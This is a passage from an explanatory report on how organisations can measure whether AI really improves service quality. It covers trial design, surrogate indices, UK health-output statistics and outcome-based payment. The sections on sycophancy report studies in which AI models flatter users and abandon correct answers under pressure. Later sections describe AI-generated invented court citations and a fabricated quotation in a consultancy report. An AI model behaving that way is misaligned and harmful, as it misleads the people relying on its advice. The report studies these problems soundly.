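Someone who reports saving time with AI may not know how much time the result took from the person who received it. At JetBrains, 55% of the 299 staff who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among others. The question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so a company that added up those answers would leave out the time spent handling colleagues' material.

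The typical coding-agent user reported saving 10 hours a week, an even larger saving if the answers are accurate. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that in 59% of cases, users described part of the week's value as experiments and learning that had not yet produced a tangible result.

An earlier survey by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab popularised the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that 40% of 1,150 US employees had received workslop in the past month and spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece. BetterUp's own page gives the same 40% but a sample of 1,004. The researchers put the cost at over $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000 people, based on $186 a month for each of the 4,000 or so who receive workslop. That figure depends on the recipients' own estimates of the time they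 lost.

Recipients also have to guess whether a colleague used AI. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. A recipient may blame AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote without it, or may not suspect AI in a polished memo with a wrong figure. Offices also produced bad memos before AI, and neither survey measured how much time people spent fixing them then. AI probably does create extra checking, but the amount is uncertain.

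### Why clients like agreeable advice

AI models tend to agree with users and validate what they have done, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. Some got a version that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and others got one that did so less often. Compared with the second group, the first group was surer of being in the right (ratings 25% higher) and less willing to repair the relationship (10% lower). They also rated the AI's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

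In the final version of their paper, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper's three experiments, with 2,405 participants, measured what participants intended to do, not whether they apologised.

User ratings can also fail to reflect a large loss of accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested it on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. It was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree strongly. People then used these versions to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the version told to agree strongly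 did not differ significantly from their ratings of the default.

Participants did not rate the factual answers, and with about 50 people per version in each study, small differences could have gone undetected. The final emails were about equally good across versions. Still, a company that monitored only satisfaction could easily miss that its assistant had started giving in to customers who were wrong.

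Flattering advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices about things like investing and giving money away, with or without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those with the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without it. Chatbot users were also slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, opinions converged less, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable.

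The two results are compatible, because Cheng's team compared flattering advice with franker advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. The three studies also suggest that approval peaks near the level of flattery that companies already supply, since users rated an AI lower when it was franker than usual and no higher when it was more flattering. If a debt advice line made its assistant franker with clients who cannot keep their car, its satisfaction score might therefore fall as its advice improved.

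Some of what clients enjoy about a service, such as feeling understood, is a real benefit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those given a flattering AI became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, largely because they felt understood. A survey is the right way to find out whether people felt understood, but people who feel understood can still get bad advice.

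### People who do not answer

Satisfaction scores also depend on who replies. Clients who gave up halfway, lost their home or cannot read the language of the survey are likely to be missing. Suppose an advice line introduces a chatbot, and unhappy clients then more often abandon the chat before the survey appears. The line's satisfaction score could rise even if it solves no more problems than before.

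| | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 700 | 600 |
| Replies from clients with a solved problem | 140 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| Replies from other clients | 15 (5%) | 8 (2%) |
| Satisfied, among those who replied | 90% | 94% |

The score rises by four points while the share of clients helped falls by ten. In another service, angry clients might be the most likely to reply, and the error would be in the opposite direction. If the advice line knows nothing about the clients who didn't reply, it can conclude only that between 14% and 98.5% of its clients were satisfied before the chatbot was introduced.

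Staff surveys can also be biased by who chooses to respond. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its May survey responded, and 15.8% of JetBrains employees answered theirs. In *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), 86.4% of respondents at software organisations reported a better development process, but the researchers could not calculate a response rate because the organisations had passed on the invitation. An organisation can estimate the bias by persistently contacting a small random sample of non-respondents, or by comparing non-respondents' records with those of respondents.

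### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Deloitte

Companies choose which of their own results to publish. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human agents on customer satisfaction. It also said repeat inquiries fell by 25% and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11 (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Fortune (2024) reported that the apparent success had changed how Klarna hired.

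These numbers are hard to reconcile. Seven hundred people working 160 hours a month have about 6.7 million minutes, or roughly 3 minutes per conversation rather than the reported 11. Human agents may have handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included waiting. The assistant may also have taken mostly the quick questions, which would explain some of its speed. Repeat inquiries are the best evidence of quality in the announcement, although they would also fall if more customers gave up.

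In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing work equivalent to that of 853 agents. The admission is more believable than the original claims because it was embarrassing to make, but outsiders can't use either to measure how quality changed.

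In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week and that it would cut 45 jobs. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank dropped the cuts, apologised and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate. Even a real fall in calls would not have shown that the service had improved, since callers may stop ringing because the bot helped them or because they are tired of it.

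Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o system, and the firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood. It had accepted and published the original without catching the errors, so its approval was poor evidence of the report's quality.

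The public learned of these cases because a chief executive gave an interview, a union objected and an academic checked the references. Services that got worse without any of this happening did not make the news, so nobody can use these stories to estimate how often AI lowers quality.

### Counting invented court citations

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court documents citing cases that an AI model made up. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on such material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). An earlier version of the page had 1,352. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by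 late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

The database proves that the problem is widespread and shows how courts respond. It cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin states plainly that it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. The total depends on how many people use AI, how often it invents a case, and how often a judge notices and writes about it. These invented figures show how the total can mislead:

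| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that reach the database | 10% | 15% |
| Cases in the database | 200 | 750 |

The database nearly quadruples while the error rate falls by three quarters. Courts still face more fake citations, which matters to judges, but a lawyer deciding whether to use the tool needs to know the error rate.

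Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people without lawyers. Their filings may contain more errors, or lawyers may catch more of their own mistakes before filing. Many of these people could not get a lawyer, and the count does not show whether they would have done better with no help at all.

A law office can estimate its own error rate by looking up every citation in a random sample of its filings. Hicks's organisation, Free Law Project, makes free tools for checking AI's work against court records. This kind of check catches citations to cases that do not exist, but not citations to real cases that hurt the client's argument.

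## How an organisation can measure quality-adjusted output

An office that checks its own citations learns whether citation errors are becoming less common, but to find out whether AI has improved the whole service, it has to know what happened to its clients and how many of them would have done as well without the office's help.

Suppose a legal advice office defends tenants against eviction and counts a case as a success if the tenant still has the home six months later. In its first year with AI, it handles more cases and spends less on each:

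| | Year before AI | Year with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,300 | up 30% |
| Cost per case | $400 | $320 | down 20% |
| Success rate | 60% | 54% | down 6 points |
| Successes | 600 | 702 | up 17% |
| Cost per success | $667 | $593 | down 11% |
| Successes the office caused, if 40% would have succeeded unaided | 200 | 182 | down 9% |
| Cost per success caused | $2,000 | $2,286 | up 14% |

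The cost per success improved, but fewer of the 1,300 people kept their homes than would have under the old arrangement. The office used to have room for only 1,000 clients, of whom 600 would have kept their homes. The other 300 would have got no help, and 120 of them would have kept their homes anyway. That makes 720 people, compared with 702 now.

The office's ordinary records contain the first two rows of the table. The following steps supply the rest:

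1. Define the completed case, meaning everything the office does for one person's problem.
2. Choose the outcome with the people the office serves.
3. Measure it independently of the AI and of the staff whom managers judge by it.
4. Randomise or stagger the rollout, and keep a holdout, a randomly chosen part of the work that goes on without the AI.
5. Audit a random sample of cases.
6. Adjust for case mix.
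7. Calculate the result under several assumptions.

### Defining the case and its outcome

If the unit of output is smaller than a case, one case can be counted more than once. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), for example, counts a new unit of hospital activity when a patient moves from one consultant to another during a stay, while researchers at the University of York count the whole stay once. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) recommended that the ONS weigh the costs and benefits of switching to the York data. An advice office would have the same problem if it counted a client who starts with a chatbot and moves to an adviser as two cases. It also needs a rule for people who come back, such as reopening the old case if the same problem returns within three months. Clients who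 give up halfway should be counted as failures unless the office learns that their problem was solved.

Staff and clients may disagree about what success means. An adviser may count a dismissed eviction claim as a win, while the tenant mainly wanted the damp repaired, or three months to find somewhere better. Interviews with twenty or thirty former clients would reveal most such disagreements. The office should choose which outcomes to measure before the rollout, when nobody knows which choice will make the AI look better.

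An organisation that uses several outcomes also has to weight them. For the courts, the UK Statistics Authority recommended a quality adjustment based 40% on reoffending and 60% on how promptly courts deal with cases. If a court got faster but more offenders returned, its measured quality could rise or fall depending on the weights. The review called for such weights to reflect society's preferences as objectively as possible, and for research into whether legal aid is an output or only a stage in producing justice. An office can largely avoid that question by counting the homes its clients keep rather than the cases it handles.

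The measurement should come from court records, or from a caller outside the team who does not know whether the adviser used AI. Notes that the AI writes and forms that advisers fill in about their own cases are unsuitable. Voluntary feedback is also a poor source. NHS England advised the ONS against using the Family and Friends Test, which patients can choose not to answer, because the results were probably biased.

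### Randomising clients or advisers

The simplest trial randomises clients, so that each adviser handles some cases with AI and some without. But the adviser's unaided work may improve as she learns from the tool, or get worse as she comes to rely on it, and her use of the tool also changes with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that advises people on decisions and found that only 51 dealt with repeated use.

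An AI tool's overall effect is the sum of an immediate effect, which appears the first time someone uses it, and a habituation effect, which builds up with use. Suppose a tool raises an adviser's success rate by 5 points at first, but after months of constant use she stops checking its drafts, which lowers her success rate by 8 points. The overall effect is 5 − 8 = −3 points. In a trial that gives her the tool for a random half of her cases, she may form only half the habit and lose only 4 points. The trial would then measure an effect of 5 − 4 = +1 point, and the office would adopt a tool that harms its clients.

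Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising staff into four groups: some always have the tool, some never do, some start using it at staggered dates, and some lose it at staggered dates. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it has weakened or strengthened their own skills. Such a trial could test whether the fall in detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors came from a loss of skill.

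The design needs at least twice as many advisers as time periods, and it estimates the overall effect less precisely than a trial in which half the staff have the tool throughout. Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering that simpler trial when there are few staff. Their method also assumes that the software stays the same, which is unlikely for a commercial AI product over a year. The office should at least record the date of each new version.

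### Auditing and adjusting for case mix

Each month, someone outside the team should draw a random sample of closed cases, listen to the recorded calls, and check that the file is complete and that the recorded outcome is true. If an automated grader marks every file, the organisation can use the same sample to correct the grader's bias.

Adjusting for case mix can reverse the result. Suppose the office sorts its cases into simple and hard ones at first contact, and knows how often each kind of client would succeed unaided:

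| | Year before AI | Year with AI | Would succeed unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 600, of which 70% succeed | 650, of which 66% succeed | 50% |
| Hard cases | 400, of which 45% succeed | 650, of which 42% succeed | 25% |
| All cases | 1,000, of which 60% succeed | 1,300, of which 54% succeed | 40%, then 37.5% |

With the old mix of cases, the new success rate would be 56.4% (0.6 × 66 + 0.4 × 42). So 3.6 points of the 6-point fall come from worse results on similar cases, and 2.4 points come from taking harder ones.

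The hard cases also change the number of successes the office caused, because few of those clients would have succeeded without help. The office now causes 104 successes in simple cases (16% of 650) and about 110 in hard ones (17% of 650). The total is about 215, compared with 200 the year before, and each costs 3% less. The first table showed a decline only because it was based on the assumption that 40% of clients would have succeeded without help in both years.

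This correction depends on sorting cases accurately. An AI intake tool can distort the sorting by recording more complications, just as extra diagnoses distort risk adjustment in medicine. It is safer to sort by facts that don't depend on who writes the notes, such as the rent owed and the days until the hearing.

### Calculating under several assumptions

The share of clients who would succeed unaided is the most important number in the example and the hardest to find. This table applies one share to both years, with no adjustment for case mix:

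| Would succeed unaided | Successes caused, before and after | Change | Change in cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 and 702 | up 17% | down 11% |
| 30% | 300 and 312 | up 4% | none |
| 40% | 200 and 182 | down 9% | up 14% |
| 50% | 100 and 52 | down 48% | up 100% |

The office causes more successes than before only if the share is below 34%. A holdout of cases without AI shows how AI affects the success rate, but researchers cannot use it to estimate the share, because those clients still get an adviser. To measure what the office itself adds, researchers need a comparison group of people who got no help. The fairest way to form one is a lottery among applicants the office has no room for, as in the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau study.

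The 6-point fall in the success rate is also uncertain because of chance. With 1,000 and 1,300 cases, its margin of error is about 4 points. If the true fall were under 4.6 points, the office would be causing more successes than before, even if the unaided share were 40%. The office should choose its main assumption before it sees the data and publish the others beside it, because choosing afterwards would let it report either a gain or a loss.

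### Price-index failures and their counterparts

Most of the errors that distort price indices can also distort an organisation's own figures:

| In a price index | In an organisation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A matched-model index drops products that disappear | The success rate leaves out clients who gave up | Follow everyone who made contact |
| A hedonic index trusts buyers who cannot judge quality | Satisfaction rises while the advice gets worse | Take outcomes from records or from callers outside the team |
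| A visible feature stops indicating quality | Advisers sign AI drafts after a glance | Have experts audit a random sample |
| Cost-based adjustment misses cheap improvements | Weighting cases by staff hours makes faster work look like less output | Give equal results equal weight |
| Benchmarks rank AI models correctly but misstate the gaps | Two marking schemes agree on the better tool but not on how much better | Compare gaps in scores with gaps in outcomes |
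| A disease-based index counts a patient whose care stopped too soon | One chatbot exchange counts as a case | Count completed cases and their outcomes |
| Extra diagnoses make the average patient look healthier | AI intake opens more minor cases | Sort cases by fixed rules, or track a fixed group |
| Medicine gets credit for gains that came from elsewhere | The office counts clients who would have won anyway | Compare with a random group that got no help |
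| The result depends on the value of a life-year | The result depends on how much a home counts against a smaller debt | Publish results under several weights |
| Costs come years before benefits | A tenant keeps the home for six months and then loses it | Follow a sample for longer |

### How many clients a trial needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people each group needs is

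n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Detecting a fall in success from 60% to 54% takes about 1,070 clients per group, or some 20 months of the office's cases. Rare outcomes are much harder. A service that wants to know whether AI has cut bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5% needs about 10,800 people per group.

A trial needs more clients if it randomises staff, because clients of the same adviser tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies the number of clients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clients per adviser and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between advisers. With 100 clients per adviser and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99. The trial then needs about 21,500 clients and 215 advisers in each group, which few organisations have.

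Organisations can pool their trials. Twenty offices with 540 clients in each group would together reach the 10,800 if they define the outcome the same way and compare clients within each office. Comparing within offices avoids the distortion that may have affected the raw figures in the Kenyan trial.

Longer follow-up reduces the number of people needed when bad outcomes accumulate. If the rates of bad outcomes double to 4% and 3%, each group needs only about 5,300 people. But the office waits longer for an answer and loses touch with more clients.

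### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Early indicators can shorten the wait for a final result if the organisation has good evidence that they predict it. Athey and colleagues' surrogate index combines several indicators into one forecast of the long-run outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies do this, defines the index as a prediction based on short-term measures and people's starting characteristics. Researchers fit the prediction to older cases whose final outcomes they know, apply it to everyone in a new trial, and compare the average prediction for people with and without the tool.

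Suppose that, in the office's old records, 80% of tenants who had a repayment plan within six weeks kept their homes for a year, compared with 45% of the others. In a trial, 50% of the AI group and 40% of the other group have a plan by then:

- with AI, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 45% = 62.5%
- without AI, 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 45% = 59%

Using the index, the office can predict after six weeks, instead of a year, that AI will save 3.5 more homes per 100 clients.

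*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The trial must assign the tool in effect at random. The early measures must capture the tool's whole effect on the final outcome, which is Ross Prentice's condition for a valid substitute. The link between early and final results must be the same in the old records as in the trial. Suppose the AI drafts plans that clients cannot afford, so that only 70% of those with a plan keep their homes. The true share of the AI group who keep their homes is then 57.5%, and the tool has caused people to lose their homes even though the index showed a gain.

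*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden differences between clients can also make the index overstate the benefit, and that a product can raise customers' short-term engagement while fewer of them stay in the long run. In the office, organised clients may agree plans early and also keep up the rent, in which case pushing everyone into a plan would help less than the old records suggest.

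The method has a good record in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index built from early data gave estimates after the first month that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Using short-term revenue directly to decide which customers to target did not detectably improve on the existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the approach on 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that faster testing was worth the loss of reliability. That conclusion applies poorly to a legal office, because a company that runs hundreds of experiments can tolerate some wrong decisions, while an office may choose an AI system once and keep it for years. The office should treat the index as an early warning and still follow a sample of clients to the end.

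### How the UK adjusts health service output

The ONS can't use prices to value the health service's output because most patients are charged nothing, as the UK Statistics Authority points out. Instead, it counts treatments and weights each by its cost. It then adjusts the total for quality, as the Atkinson Review recommended in 2005. ONS (2019) advises statisticians to decide what they can measure and consider the limits of each indicator before they design the index for this adjustment.

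The main adjustment estimates the health that patients gain from treatment over the rest of their lives, using survival rates, the average improvement from the procedure, life expectancy and waiting time. As a simplified example, suppose an operation raises survivors' health from 0.60 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is full health, and 98% of patients survive. Counting those who die as 0, average health afterwards is 0.784, a gain of 0.184. If survival rises to 99%, the gain is 0.192, so each operation counts for about 4% more.

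If patients have 20 years to live and the hospital halves their wait from six months to three, they enjoy the benefit for 19.75 years instead of 19.5, so the operation counts for only 1.3% more. The review therefore calls the effect of waiting "trivial", but the calculation leaves out any harm patients suffer while they wait. Reviewers found links between delay and death for some treatments but too little evidence to generalise, and recommended more research. The review also recommended applying the adjustment for health gain and life expectancy to emergency care, where the ONS had left life expectancy out.

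Of the review's recommendations, the one on cost weights matters most for AI. Suppose a hospital does 100 knee replacements and moves half of them from a £7,000 overnight stay to £4,000 day surgery. Its cost-weighted output falls by 21%, from £700,000 to £550,000, even though patients get the same operation. The review recommended a single averaged weight for equivalent treatments, so that output stays level while the cost of producing it falls. It made the same change for ambulance crews who treat people by phone or at home instead of taking them to hospital.

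According to the review, growing use of digital services is likely to produce more such cases. But the ONS judges treatments equivalent mainly because they fall in the same clinical grouping, which would be weak evidence that an AI consultation is as good as the doctor's consultation it replaced. Giving both equal weight would hide any decline in care that the quality adjustment missed. Before adopting this rule, an organisation should show that outcomes are about the same.

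Preventive services need different weights again, because their value lies in the later services that people avoid needing. The review suggests valuing a preventive service at the reduction in the chance of needing a later service, multiplied by that later service's cost. If advice lowers a family's chance of needing $20,000 of emergency housing by 10 percentage points, it is worth $2,000 on this basis, whatever the advice cost. The ONS has not yet been able to apply the method, partly because it lacks data on outcomes over time.

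### Paying for outcomes

Payers can also tie payment to outcomes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a ten-year voluntary scheme called ACCESS on 5 July 2026. It pays organisations that use technology, including AI, to manage patients' long-term conditions. The scheme started with four groups of conditions and will add heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and help quitting tobacco in spring 2027 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

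CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* lists yearly payments that range from $180 a patient for chronic pain or depression to $420 for conditions such as diabetes, with lower amounts in later years. CMS withholds half until the year is over. An organisation earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet every target for their conditions. If 40% do, it earns 80% of the full amount (40 ÷ 50), and it never loses more than half. Targets depend on each patient's starting point, which gives organisations less reason to turn away the sickest patients. For high blood pressure, for example, the upper reading must fall by 15 points or end below 130.

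Several rules make the results harder to manipulate. Patients who drop out or lose touch count as failures, but those who move away do not. CMS does not accept blood pressure readings that patients report themselves. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* also provides for random audits and monitoring for overtreatment, since an organisation could hit a blood pressure target by prescribing too much.

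Some gaps remain. An organisation may report its final results up to 90 days early, or 180 days for pain and depression, and CMS still counts a success if the patient then gets worse. The organisation could therefore test patients repeatedly near the end and submit the first good reading. An organisation that already reaches 50% earns no more for reaching 70%, though CMS will publish its results. Patients often enrol when their readings are unusually high, so some will improve by chance.

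The payment formula therefore does not measure how much of the improvement the organisation caused. If the organisation charges $360 a patient and half of its patients meet their targets, each success costs $720. But if 35% of all patients would have met their targets anyway, the organisation caused success in only 15%, and each of those successes costs $2,400.

CMS will measure that difference separately. It randomly assigns about 10% of applicants to a comparison group, whose members cannot join that part of the scheme for 12 months but keep all their usual Medicare benefits. Organisations must tell applicants about the random assignment before checking their eligibility. The comparison group is national, but CMS may change the percentage or drop the group in later years. Care periods last 12 months, so the first full results cannot arrive before the middle of 2027.

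### The cost of measuring and the ethics of holdouts

Barr (2026) argues in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* that many clinics lack the systems to measure outcomes, and that this is a major reason payment schemes of this kind have had mixed results. Small providers are likely to suffer most, since a reporting system costs much the same for 200 patients as for 20,000. In *From Pledge to Practice*, the law and consulting firm Manatt considers the ACCESS rates far below what the market pays for such services. If so, the scheme may attract mainly organisations that rely heavily on software, and their results would be a poor guide to what others could achieve.

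Measurement inside one organisation can be cheaper. If a follow-up call costs $15, the legal office would spend $19,500 to reach all 1,300 clients, nearly 5% of its budget. Calling a random half would halve the cost and widen the margin of error on the success rate only from 2.7 percentage points to 3.8. Some refinements are not worth making. The UK review devised a way to adjust output for unnecessary visits to emergency departments, but the ONS decided not to use it because the effect was too small to justify the extra processing.

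An office that keeps a holdout group, served without the AI, may be denying those clients a better service. If the AI's benefit is still unproven, however, nobody knows which group is better off. The office can also limit any harm by giving holdout clients the full service it offered before and by deciding in advance what result would end the holdout.

The objection is stronger when AI lets the office help more people. In the example, an unassisted case costs $80 more than an AI-assisted one, so a 10% holdout of 130 cases costs an extra $10,400, enough to pay for 32 more AI-assisted cases. If the office's help keeps 14 in 100 of those clients in their homes, about five families lose a home because of the holdout. But the success rate in the holdout is 6 points higher, so about eight more of its 130 clients keep their homes than would have with AI. The holdout would do slightly more good than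 harm here, though the office could not have known that when it started.

Holdouts are also hard to run. Advisers may object to working without AI, as many of the developers METR approached did. Suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, where a manager cannot easily switch it off. Clients whose adviser works without AI can also consult a chatbot themselves. Rotating the holdout among advisers spreads the burden, but each adviser then carries habits learned with the tool into her unassisted work.

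A holdout can also be too small to detect a fall in success rates. With 130 holdout clients and 1,170 others, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 9 points, so the office would probably miss a 6-point fall in a single year. An even split would reduce the margin to just over 5 points. An office that cannot accept an even split would have to run a small holdout for several years or share one with other offices.
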